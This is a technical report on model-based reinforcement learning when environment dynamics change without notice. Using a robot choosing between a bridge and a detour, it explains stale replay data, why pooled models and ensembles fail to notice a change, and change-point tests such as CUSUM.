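# Detecting an unannounced change in environment dynamics and re-weighting past data in model-based reinforcement learning

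## What the learner knows, what can change, and how success is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent or learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A model-based learner also builds a model of its environment by estimating from recorded experience what each action leads to, and it uses this model to choose its actions. This reduces the number of real trials it needs, which matters when every trial wears out a robot or takes an hour. But the estimates hold only while the environment behaves as it did when the learner recorded the data, and real environments change, usually without notice. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, lists worn motors, shifted loads and stiffened joints among the things that alter how a robot's body responds.

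### The decision process, the model and the buffer

The standard formal description of the learner's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the learner observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and gives a reward $r$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected return.

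The learner does not know $P$, the environment's true dynamics. Its estimate of $P$ is the transition model. With few states and actions a table of frequencies will do:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x} n(s,a,x)}$$

Here $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, and the sum runs over all next states $x$. Every transition counts equally, however old it is. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. A world model is a neural transition model, usually over a compressed version of the state, whose predictions the learner uses to train a policy or plan its actions.

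Planning means working out good actions from the model instead of from fresh experience. A model, as Moerland and colleagues define it, has the advantage that the learner can query it from any state, any number of times, whereas in the real world it must continue from the state its last action led to. The classic algorithm of this kind is Dyna-Q, which goes back to Richard Sutton's work in 1990. After each real step, it updates its estimate of how good the chosen action was, records the transition in its model, and performs $K$ further updates on transitions that the model generates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that planning here uses the same update rule as learning from real steps, and only the source of the data differs. With $K$ at 50, the learner makes fifty updates from the model for each one from real experience, and all fifty will be wrong if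 the model is wrong.

The learner stores past transitions in a replay buffer and uses them to train both its model and its policy. Moerland and colleagues point out that one can regard the buffer itself as a transition model that keeps the raw observations instead of summarising them in a table. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) uses a buffer with room for a million transitions, and its baseline learner samples from all of it.

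### The bridge and the detour

The running example is a robot that makes the same trip repeatedly, either crossing a bridge or taking a detour each time. The bridge takes 2 minutes if the crossing succeeds and 10 if it fails. The detour always takes 5. In MDP terms, the fork in the road is the state, the two routes are the actions, success and failure are the two possible next states after the bridge, and the reward is minus the number of minutes.

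Crossing succeeds with probability $p = 0.9$. The robot has 200 crossings on record, 180 of them successes, so its table puts the probability at exactly 0.9. The expected crossing time is

$$2p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 8p,$$

which comes to 2.8 minutes, and planning favours the bridge. Then, unannounced, $p$ falls to 0.5. A crossing now takes 6 minutes on average and the detour is better by one. The two routes break even at $p = 0.625$.

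That threshold matters more than the exact value of $p$. If the probability had fallen only to 0.7, a crossing would take 4.4 minutes on average and the robot should carry on as before, because the error in its model would not change the best choice.

### Which changes spoil the record

Researchers use "distribution shift" for several things. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) try to sort them by which of five parts of a single step has changed: the starting state, the way observations arise from states, the way the learner's chosen actions are carried out, the transition dynamics or the rewards. The dynamics and the rewards matter most here, along with changes in the learner's own behavior, which Wibowo and colleagues deliberately exclude.

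The bridge is an example of a change in the dynamics. The 180 recorded successes really occurred, but they are misleading evidence about what the bridge does now.

A change in the rewards alone does not make past data about the dynamics out of date. If the bridge now has a toll, the best route may change, but the record of how often the robot got across is still accurate, and only the reward attached to each crossing needs correcting. The literature partly separates these cases. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, describes settings in which only the goal changes, settings in which only the dynamics change, and the most common mixed case, in which both may change.

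The mix of visited states also changes as the policy improves, and the buffer fills with transitions from states the learner no longer visits. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022), in *Live in the Moment*, measured how this affects a model-based learner on simulated walking and running bodies whose dynamics never changed. They tested the transition model on fresh data from all the learner's past policies and, separately, on a thousand transitions from its current policy. The model did worse on the current policy, the only one the learner uses for planning. They also took the model and buffer at several points and trained the model to convergence on all the stored data, but its error on newly generated transitions hardly fell. They got better results by favouring data from past policies that resembled the current one.

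Wibowo and colleagues class this as a problem of data coverage. Every transition in such a buffer is still a correct sample of what its action does in its state, but the learner has too few of the samples it needs. A recorded transition becomes wrong only if the dynamics change. Prediction error can rise both when the bridge weakens and when the robot strays onto unfamiliar roads, and Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the source from the data alone as an open problem.

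### How a change unfolds

In their survey of agents that adapt without retraining, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) recommend describing any changing environment by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how directly the agent can observe it. This report covers unannounced changes in dynamics, so its cases differ mostly in how the change unfolds over time.

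The bridge change is abrupt, like the changes in the piecewise-stationary setting. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) defines this setting as one where the dynamics and rewards stay fixed between an unknown number of change points and jump at each one. A regime is one of these fixed stretches, or the dynamics that hold during it. Dynamics can also change gradually, without distinct change points. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models gradual change with a hidden parameter that sets the dynamics and varies like a noisy sine wave, so the environment changes slightly at every step.

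Theorists measure abrupt change by counting the change points, and drift by a variation budget, which is an upper bound on the sum of all the step-to-step changes in the dynamics over the whole run. If the size of each change is the largest change in any one probability, a single drop in $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 uses 0.4 of the budget, and so does a slide from 0.9 to 0.5 in a hundred steps of 0.004. But the drop counts as one change point and the slide as 100, so guarantees stated in one measure do not convert neatly into the other. This difference may matter less in practice. Gerogiannis and colleagues cite results on bandits (problems with a choice of actions but no states) in which methods designed for abrupt change also handled drift well, and beat methods tuned for drift.

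A change may also be local. In the bridge example, the probabilities of success and failure both changed, but everything the robot has recorded about the detour remains true. Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, use a blocked route as an example and formalise the idea by letting at most a small fraction of the reward and transition entries change at a time. Their learner is told when a change may have happened, so it doesn't have to detect the change point, but it does have to find out which entries changed.

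Finally, old dynamics can come back. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) gives the example of someone who learns to walk on crutches after an accident and later returns to a normal gait. Similarly, if somebody repairs the bridge, the 200 old crossings become the best data the robot has. Yang and colleagues therefore define staleness by regime rather than by age. Under their definition, a stored transition is stale if the regime that produced it differs from the present one. This definition is clean but coarse, because it would also mark the robot's old detour trips as stale although nothing about the detour has changed. In this report, a transition is stale only if its own dynamics no longer hold.

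Stale data come from the learner's own environment at an earlier time, while source data come from a different environment, such as a simulator of the bridge or the logs of a lighter robot. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) likewise separates non-stationary reinforcement learning from "off-dynamics" reinforcement learning, which transfers policies between environments with different dynamics. The learner knows which transitions are source data, though these may never have matched its environment. Stale data did match it until the change point, which the learner has to infer. Deciding how far to trust a given transition is much the same problem for both.

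### Delay, false alarms, regret and return

For a learner that raises an alarm when it judges that the dynamics have changed, the detection delay is the time between the change point and the alarm. Alegre and colleagues use the worst-case delay, which is the expected delay when the change comes at the moment least favourable to the test. They define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the mean time to an alarm when the dynamics never change. If the robot's test would raise an alarm on average once in every 1,000 crossings of a sound bridge, the rate is 0.001 per crossing. A more sensitive test shortens the delay but raises the false-alarm rate, so Alegre and colleagues set a maximum for that rate and minimise the worst-case delay within that limit.

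The two errors can waste different amounts of time. Each trip over the weakened bridge before the alarm wastes one minute in expectation. A false alarm that sends the robot by the detour while $p$ is still 0.9 wastes 2.2 minutes per trip, and the robot does not make the bridge crossings that might correct the mistake.

Dynamic regret puts such losses on a single scale. Over $T$ episodes (here, trips) Gerogiannis and colleagues define it as

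$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_t^{*}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the state in which episode $t$ starts, $V_t^{*}$ is the expected return of the best policy for the dynamics of that episode and $V_t^{\pi}$ is that of the learner's policy. The moving comparison is essential. Suppose that the robot makes 1,000 trips, the bridge weakens after 500, and the robot never stops using it. Its expected total is 4,400 minutes. Always taking the detour would have cost 5,000, so measured against the best single route the robot has no regret at all. Against a robot that switched at the change point, which needs 3,900 minutes, its dynamic regret is 500.

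Computing dynamic regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which is unknown outside small problems. Experiments therefore tend to report the return after the change. Yang and colleagues average it over the 90,000 frames (simulator time steps) that follow the change. This is straightforward when the change is permanent, but in their recurring condition the dynamics switch between the original and altered regimes every 20,000 frames, so the average mixes performance in both.

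Run and Ding object to averages more generally, because a learner that recovers immediately can score the same as one that collapses after every change but does very well in between. Yang avoids this problem by reporting the first 30,000 of the 90,000 frames separately from the rest. After gravity doubled, one way of responding led another by 153 points of return in the first period and by 18 in the second. The second lead was within the variation between runs, so the advantage came from faster recovery. Run and Ding also define recovery time directly, as the time until the learner's return, averaged over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction of the optimum. This definition works only when returns are positive. On the road with the weakened bridge, the robot's best return is minus 5. Nine-tenths of that is minus 4.5, which is higher than any policy can average.

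### Two decisions

The robot at the fork has to decide whether something has changed and which data to use now. It could try to skip the first decision, for instance by always using only its last 50 crossings, as some methods in later sections do, but it cannot avoid the second. Suppose a perfect alarm goes off twelve crossings after the bridge weakens. If the robot keeps all its data at full weight and six of the twelve crossings succeeded, it estimates $p$ as 186 out of 212, or 0.88, and keeps using the bridge. If it discards the old data, it has only twelve crossings to estimate from. With $p$ at 0.5, there is about a one-in-five chance that eight or more of them succeeded, which would put the estimate above 0.625 and also lead the robot to keep using the bridge.

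## Why a transition model that assumes no change fails after one

After the bridge weakens, the robot's table pools crossings from before and after the change. Suppose the robot makes 20 more crossings and 10 succeed, the expected number at $p = 0.5$. The table then holds 190 successes in 220 crossings, an estimate of 0.864. With that estimate, the robot predicts a crossing time of 3.1 minutes, about half the true average of 6, and still plans to take the bridge.

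With $n_0$ crossings from before the change point, at success probability $p_0$, and $n$ from after it, at $p_1$, the pooled estimate is on average

$$\frac{n_0 p_0 + n p_1}{n_0 + n}.$$

Setting this equal to the break-even probability $c = 0.625$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = n_0\,\frac{p_0 - c}{c - p_1} = 200 \times \frac{0.275}{0.125} = 440.$$

So the robot makes about 440 bad crossings before it switches to the detour, and each wastes a minute. With 2,000 old crossings on record it would make 4,400, because the delay is proportional to the amount of stale data. A larger drop in the success rate does not increase the total time wasted. If every crossing failed, the robot would switch after 88 crossings that wasted 5 minutes each, which is also 440 minutes. The number of bad crossings is inversely proportional to $c - p_1$, and each wastes $8(c - p_1)$ minutes, so the total depends only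 on how many old crossings there are and how far their success rate is above break-even.

### A small standard error around the wrong value

After the 20 new crossings, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.023 by the usual formula $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, with $N = 220$, but it is almost 16 standard errors above the true value of 0.5. The formula measures how much the estimate would vary between repeated samples of 220 crossings with one fixed success probability, and the bridge's success probability changed during the robot's sample. After 440 new crossings, the standard error has fallen to 0.019, but the estimate is still 0.125 too high. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate would not, on average, include the true value until the robot had made about 6,200 new crossings.

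The new crossings contain strong evidence of the change. If $p$ were still 0.9, ten or fewer successes in 20 crossings would happen about seven times in a million. The table loses this evidence because it adds the new counts to the old ones without recording the order of the crossings.

More elaborate models have the same defect. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, call it the stale data problem and analyze it for Gaussian processes. For each input $z$ (here a state and an action), a Gaussian process gives a prediction $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$. It computes them using a kernel, a function that measures how similar $z$ is to the inputs in the data. If the kernel is fixed, $\sigma(z)$ depends on the recorded inputs but not on the recorded outcomes. So $\sigma$ would be the same whether the last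 20 crossings all succeeded or all failed, and every further crossing would reduce it.

If the dynamics never change, the standard guarantee is that the prediction error stays below $\beta\,\sigma(z)$ everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$. Lemma 1 of Iten and colleagues extends this to changing dynamics. For a learner in episode $n$ that has fitted its model to episodes $m$ to $n-1$, it states that

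$$\left|f_n(z) - \mu_{m:n-1}(z)\right| \;\le\; \beta\,\sigma_{m:n-1}(z) \;+\; \xi \sum_{s=m}^{n-1} \left\|f_{s+1} - f_s\right\|.$$

Here $f_n$ is the true function that gives one coordinate of the next state in episode $n$. The first term on the right is the usual confidence width. For a learner that empties its buffer at fixed intervals, its multiplier is

$$\beta = B + \sigma_0\sqrt{2\left(G + d\log(1/\delta)\right)},$$

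where $B$ bounds the size of the true function, $\sigma_0$ is the noise level, $d$ is the number of state coordinates, and $G$, the maximum information gain, is the most that the retained number of observations could reveal about the function.

The second term is the addition for drift. The sum adds up the changes in the dynamics from each episode to the next, starting at the oldest episode the learner still uses. It is the part of the variation budget that the retained data span. The coefficient is

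$$\xi = \frac{2k_{\max}\sqrt{(n-m)(1+\sigma_0^2)\,G}}{\sigma_0^2},$$

with $k_{\max}$ an upper bound on the kernel, so it grows with the number of retained episodes. An abrupt change contributes one non-zero entry to the sum, and the entry stays there until the learner drops the last episode from before the change point. Once all the data come from the present regime, the sum is zero and the ordinary guarantee applies again.

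The learner cannot compute the drift term because it does not know how much the dynamics have changed. The term is also a worst case, so after a single change it keeps growing as the learner adds episodes, even though the robot's pooled estimate slowly improves. The lemma shows that $\beta\sigma$ alone is no longer a valid error bar, but the learner cannot use it to determine how wrong the model is. Iten and colleagues respond by restricting the buffer to recent episodes.

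### From a wrong prediction to lost return

Maity and colleagues derive a bound on how much return a learner loses by planning in a wrong model. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the estimated model, and let its loss be the optimal return in the true environment minus the return that $\hat\pi$ gets there. Then

$$\text{loss}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\left[e_R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e_P(s,a)\right].$$

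Here $e_R$ is the error in the expected reward, $e_P$ is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. The weight $w(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time spent on state $s$ and action $a$, averaged over the truly optimal policy and $\hat\pi$, so errors at state-action pairs that neither policy visits have zero weight.

The proof compares $\hat\pi$ with the truly optimal policy, both in the model and in the real environment. In the model, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well. If it does worse in the real environment, the model's value for the optimal policy must be too low, its value for $\hat\pi$ too high, or both. The loss is at most the sum of these two errors, which is where the 2 in the bound comes from.

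An error in the reward counts each time the policy reaches it, and the discounted number of steps, called the effective horizon, is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A transition error does more damage because it puts the wrong state into the prediction, so all the reward expected from there on may be wrong. That reward can be worth up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the multipliers for reward and transition errors are 20 and 180 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and 200 and 19,800 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

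The bridge trip has only one decision, so $\gamma$ is effectively zero and the transition term drops out. The error in $p$ makes the expected reward for crossing wrong by 2.9 minutes. The best policy takes the detour and the robot takes the bridge, so the bridge has a weight of one half and the bound is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.9 = 2.9$ minutes per trip. The true loss is 1 minute. The bound is 1.9 minutes higher because the proof does not use the fact that the bridge is 1.9 minutes faster than the detour in the model.

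Bounds of this kind can be very loose over long horizons. The classic one, the simulation lemma, limits how much model errors can change a policy's value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the original version becomes vacuous at the large discount factors practitioners often use, and derives the tightest possible version.

Maity and colleagues also simulated a learner that pools its full history. Their environment had 50 states and four actions, or 200 state-action pairs. In one setting, four pairs got new rewards and four got new transition probabilities at each boundary in a series. The pooled learner's average loss rose as the boundaries accumulated, even though it had more data each time and each boundary left 98 percent of the entries unchanged.

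### Planning favours optimistic errors

A planner picks the action with the highest predicted return, which may be high because the action is good or because the model overrates it. Actions that the model underrates tend to go unused. Suppose a second bridge improved from 0.5 to 0.9 on the day the first dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. A model that still held the old values would overrate the first bridge by as much as it underrated the second, so its errors would average to zero, but the robot would cross only the first bridge.

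This is usually called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning and repairing world models, describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the true environment. Researchers have mostly expected this problem where data are scarce. After a change point, it can also arise where data are most plentiful, because the old policy collected most of its data on the routes that used to be best.

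*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The models of the old and the weakened bridge meet this definition, but the milder fall to 0.7, which leaves the best route unchanged, would not. The paper proves that, over all stationary policies in a finite environment, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank every pair of policies the same way or one of them makes all policies equally good. But it also notes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice.

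Its more practical result is a safe horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Then the true and the estimated model never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

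$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\Delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the maximum reward for a single step, a model with $\Delta = 0.01$ is safe up to 11 steps. The robot's pooled table has $\Delta = 0.364$ and is safe up to 2.7 steps. Because $\Delta$ is a maximum, one weakened bridge sets this limit for the entire map, however accurate the rest is. The guarantee is therefore very conservative when a change is local.

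Planners often work well enough with imperfect models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead, carries out an action and plans again. In ten test episodes for each of three training runs on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated balancing task, its predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning explain this, but the test did not involve a change of dynamics. Replanning starts each prediction from the robot's actual state, which stops errors from building up over a long plan. It does not correct the model, so the robot would choose the bridge again at the next fork.

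### Why agreement between models is no warning

A common safeguard is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. The learner treats the model as uncertain where the networks' predictions differ. This helps where data are scarce, because few examples constrain the predictions there.

Using an ensemble of models does not help at the bridge. Suppose the robot built five tables, each from its own random resample of the 220 crossings. Their estimates would scatter around 0.864 with a spread of about 0.023, and the robot would choose the bridge whichever table it used. The estimates are similar because they all come from the same 220 crossings, 200 of which are stale.

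*Position* (2025), which argues that current methods of estimating a model's uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, shows the same effect on synthetic data. In one region, its ensemble had a systematic error because regularization (a penalty that keeps the fitted function simple) prevented it from learning the true curve. The members agreed there, so the ensemble's estimate of its uncertainty about the curve was low. It attributed the misfit to noise in the observations, though there was almost none. A pooled table treats a weakened bridge in much the same way, although the ensemble's error did not come from a change of regime. The table cannot represent a change in the bridge, so it treats the extra failures as chance failures of a bridge that holds 86 percent of the time.

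*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that when a calibrated model gives a distribution over probabilities, the spread of that distribution cannot express the model's bias. But it argues that such a model can still deserve trust locally, where it is calibrated. This is reasonable for fixed dynamics, but after a change point, the learner's calibration checks on old data are out of date.

Disagreement between models is also a limited guide to prediction error even when the dynamics have not changed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five world models that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 under the actions of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 under random actions. So disagreement is most reliable near the training data. A change in the dynamics can leave the robot in those familiar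 states but make the models' shared prediction wrong.

### The local-change tests of 2020 and 2022

If a model-based learner uses its model, one new fact should change its behavior everywhere the fact matters. A robot that finds the bridge closed should choose another route from any starting point, without driving each road again. Two papers tested whether the deep model-based systems of their time could do this. Newer systems have since replaced those systems, so the scores are out of date, but the causes of failure are still instructive.

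Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed the Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places the best policy heads for T1. Later T1 pays only 1 and the best policy heads for T2. The learner trains in three phases:

1. It trains on the original task until it has converged.
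2. The reward at T1 drops, and the learner trains only in a small zone around T1. A one-way passage keeps it there, so it sees the new reward and nothing else.
3. It trains on the changed task from starting points that let it explore the whole environment.

During phase 3, the researchers regularly pause training, start the learner near the middle and record how often it reaches T2 in time. To compute LoCA regret, they multiply each shortfall from a perfect score by the number of training steps between evaluations and add up the results. A regret of zero means that the learner had the right policy from the start of phase 3, after seeing the change only locally.

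On a small grid, a tabular learner that replanned over all states scored zero, even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly. Q-learning, which has no model, scored about 39,500. A model that predicted five steps ahead was better at learning the task from scratch than one that predicted one step ahead, but it scored 34,800, much worse than the one-step model's score of about 1,700. Predictions five steps ahead depend on which actions the policy takes in between, so they still reflect the old policy.

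MuZero plans with a learned model and had reached state-of-the-art results on Atari games. Its test used a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car must climb a hill. Its best setting scored about 2,200, against 7,300 for a learner without a model (lower is better). MuZero therefore used its model, but it still needed retraining that an ideal model-based learner would not. PlaNet, which plans with a world model learned from images, could not solve the task and got no score.

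Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They asked only whether the learner's return, measured from starting points across the whole environment, got close to the optimal return during phase 2. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which trains its policy inside a world model, on a simulated two-joint arm that the learner sees through images. Neither system adapted, whether it kept its whole replay buffer or the researchers emptied the buffer at each change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions.

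DreamerV2 failed for different reasons with the full buffer and the emptied one. With the full buffer, its predicted reward at T1 stayed too high because most of the training data still showed the old reward. The prediction was still too high in phase 3, when the agent could explore everywhere again. With the emptied buffer, the prediction at T1 was correct, but the predictions for the rest of the environment were badly wrong. The network had no data from outside the zone to train on and lost what it had learned about that area, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. PlaNet's predictions showed a similar pattern.

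The second failure matters more here because even a learner that detected the change perfectly could have emptied its buffer at exactly the right moment, and that was not enough. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, call this the interference-forgetting dilemma. A large buffer lets old data interfere with new, and a small one makes the network forget places it has not visited lately. Wan and colleagues varied the buffer size in a simpler neural learner and found no size that avoided both problems, but a linear model whose features kept different states largely separate did adapt.

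Unlike the bridge problem, these tests changed only the reward. The original definition of a local change allows the transitions to differ as well, but the experiments kept them the same, so they do not measure how a stale transition model recovers. The same mechanism applies to transitions, because these world models learn to predict rewards and next states from the same buffer. The tests also differ from the bridge problem in confining the agent to one zone. This is harsher than most real changes, because a robot that can move around freely will revisit some of the other roads.

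Newer tests mostly measure other abilities. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) made the arm test harder by placing T1 at random on a circle, again for PlaNet and Dreamer agents. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) lets a learner explore without rewards and then gives it tasks in an altered environment. One kind of task is to detect that the dynamics have changed, which LoCA does not measure separately. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) examines whether robot-arm learners can reuse earlier skills in combined tasks without forgetting them, so old knowledge remains valid throughout. Yang's experiments with stale replay in DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, change the dynamics everywhere at once by doubling gravity, whereas the weakened bridge changes a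 single transition.

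## Statistical tests that raise an alarm

A pooled table loses the evidence of a change because it ignores the order of the transitions. Change-point tests process transitions one at a time, in order, and raise an alarm once the recent ones fit the old dynamics badly enough. The classic test is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. Its basic form requires knowing both the old and the new dynamics in advance. Most later methods don't require knowing the new dynamics.

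### CUSUM at the bridge

For every transition, CUSUM computes a log-likelihood ratio,

$$L_t = \log\frac{p_1(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)},$$

where $p_0$ stands for the old dynamics and $p_1$ for the new. The ratio is positive when the new dynamics make the observed next state more probable than the old ones do. With $p$ falling from 0.9 to 0.5, a successful crossing adds $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.588$ and a failed one adds $\log(0.5/0.1) = +1.609$. The test keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero,

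$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Without the reset to zero, old evidence of soundness would outweigh new evidence of damage, as it does in the pooled table. On a sound bridge the average step is $0.9 \times (-0.588) + 0.1 \times 1.609 = -0.368$, so the sum would be about $-74$ after 200 crossings. If the bridge then weakened, the sum would rise by 0.511 per crossing on average and take 144 crossings to return to zero. With the reset, $W_t$ is the largest sum over any unbroken run of crossings ending at the present one, or zero if every such sum is negative. CUSUM therefore searches over all possible change times while storing a single number.

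The designer sets the threshold $h$ from the highest false-alarm rate $\alpha$ they will accept. Alegre and colleagues use Gary Lorden's result that $h = |\log \alpha|$ guarantees a rate of at most $\alpha$. For one false alarm per 1,000 crossings, $h = \log 1000 = 6.91$. Five failures in a row raise the sum from zero to 8.05 and set off the alarm, while four raise it only to 6.44. Three successes are enough to cancel one failure.

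The guarantee gives a loose upper bound on the false-alarm rate at the bridge. Averaged over the possible sequences of crossings, a false alarm takes about 7,000 crossings to occur. A threshold of 5 would be enough to keep the rate near one false alarm per 1,000 crossings.

### How long the alarm takes

The delay depends on when the change comes and on where the sum stands at that moment, so theorists guarantee a worst case. There are two standard definitions. Let $\Gamma$ be the time of the alarm and $c$ the change point. The criterion that Alegre and colleagues adopt, due to Moshe Pollak, is

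$$\sup_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Gamma - c \mid \Gamma \ge c,\ \text{change at } c\right],$$

which takes the worst change time but averages over everything the learner might have observed before it. Lorden's older criterion is stricter. It also takes the worst possible history, for instance a long run of lucky successes just before the bridge weakens. For CUSUM the two agree, because no history can leave the sum below zero, and a change at the very first crossing finds it at zero anyway.

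Under either definition, the worst-case delay for a small false-alarm rate is approximately

$$\frac{h}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_{x} p_1(x)\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The denominator, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old dynamics, which measures how easily data from the new dynamics can be distinguished from data from the old. It is also the average value of $L_t$ after the change. The formula therefore divides $h$, the level the sum must reach, by the sum's average gain per observation.

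The divergence at the bridge is $0.5 \times (-0.588) + 0.5 \times 1.609 = 0.511$, and the delay is $6.91/0.511$, or about 14 crossings. The pooled table needed 440 crossings. Since each bad crossing wastes a minute, the test saves the robot about seven hours.

The approximation holds in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero. It ignores the resets after early successes, and these resets shorten the delay. It also assumes that the sum is exactly $h$ at the alarm, but the last failure usually carries the sum well past $h$, which lengthens the delay. Here the two omissions almost cancel, and the actual mean delay is 13.7 crossings. With the threshold at 5, it would be about 10.

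The divergence is asymmetric. If a repair returns the bridge from 0.5 to 0.9, a CUSUM built for that change gains only 0.368 per crossing and takes about 19 crossings to raise an alarm, because a run of successes on a mediocre bridge is weaker evidence of change than a run of failures on a good one. The robot would have to run this CUSUM alongside the first, which responds only to drops.

### When the guess about the new dynamics is wrong

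The calculation assumed that the robot knew $p$ would fall to 0.5, but in practice it would have to guess the new value. The next table gives the approximate delay, in crossings, for several true values of the new $p$ at a threshold of 6.91. It compares a CUSUM built for the true value with one built for 0.5 and one built for the break-even value of 0.625.

| True new $p$ | Built for the true value | Built for 0.5 | Built for 0.625 |
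|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 97 | 49 |

A wrong guess adds little delay if the true drop is at least as large as the designer assumed. For smaller drops the delay grows quickly, and a CUSUM designed to detect a drop to 0.5 drifts back towards zero whenever the true value is above about 0.73. This matters little at this fork, because the bridge remains the better route until $p$ falls below 0.625. I therefore expect a plain CUSUM tuned to the break-even point to be hard to improve on when there is a single probability and that point is known.

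Few learners know in advance how the dynamics will change. A transition table with 16 possible next states has 15 free probabilities for every state and action, and a change could move them in any direction. No single alternative hypothesis covers every possible change, and a CUSUM statistic designed to detect one change may drift downwards after a different one.

The generalised likelihood ratio test deals with this by letting the data choose the alternative. It fits the new probability separately for every possible change time $k$ and keeps the best combination:

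$$G_t = \max_{k \le t}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{i=k}^{t} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid p)}{P(x_i \mid p_0)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the outcome of crossing $i$. For a given $k$, the sum is largest when $p$ equals $\hat p$, the success rate from crossing $k$ onward, and it then becomes $(t-k+1)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p_0)$. In the earlier example, the twelve crossings after the change, six of them successful, contribute $12 \times 0.511 = 6.1$. If the robot also treats the old probability as unknown and estimates it from its 200 old crossings, the figure drops to 5.6, because the alternative to a change is now a single success rate of 0.88 fitted to all 212 crossings.

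This flexibility requires more computation. CUSUM tracks only one number because the same $p_1$ applies to every candidate change time. In the generalised test, each candidate has its own best $p$, so the test has to search the candidates after every observation instead of using a simple recursion. After 1,000 crossings, the robot has examined about half a million candidates in total. This is fast when each candidate requires only a success count, but a neural transition model would require fitting another network for each one. The usual remedy is to consider only the most recent change times, say the last 50, but the test then misses small changes that take more than 50 observations to show up.

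The generalised test also needs a higher threshold than CUSUM, because it uses whichever failure rate best fits the data, even when a run of failures is due to chance. A single failure adds $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$ to the statistic, since the best fit to one failure is a bridge that always fails. Three failures in a row bring the statistic to 6.91, which equals the CUSUM threshold, whereas CUSUM needed a fifth failure to pass it. A sound bridge fails three times in a row by chance about once in 1,100 crossings, and longer runs with unusually many failures cause additional false alarms.

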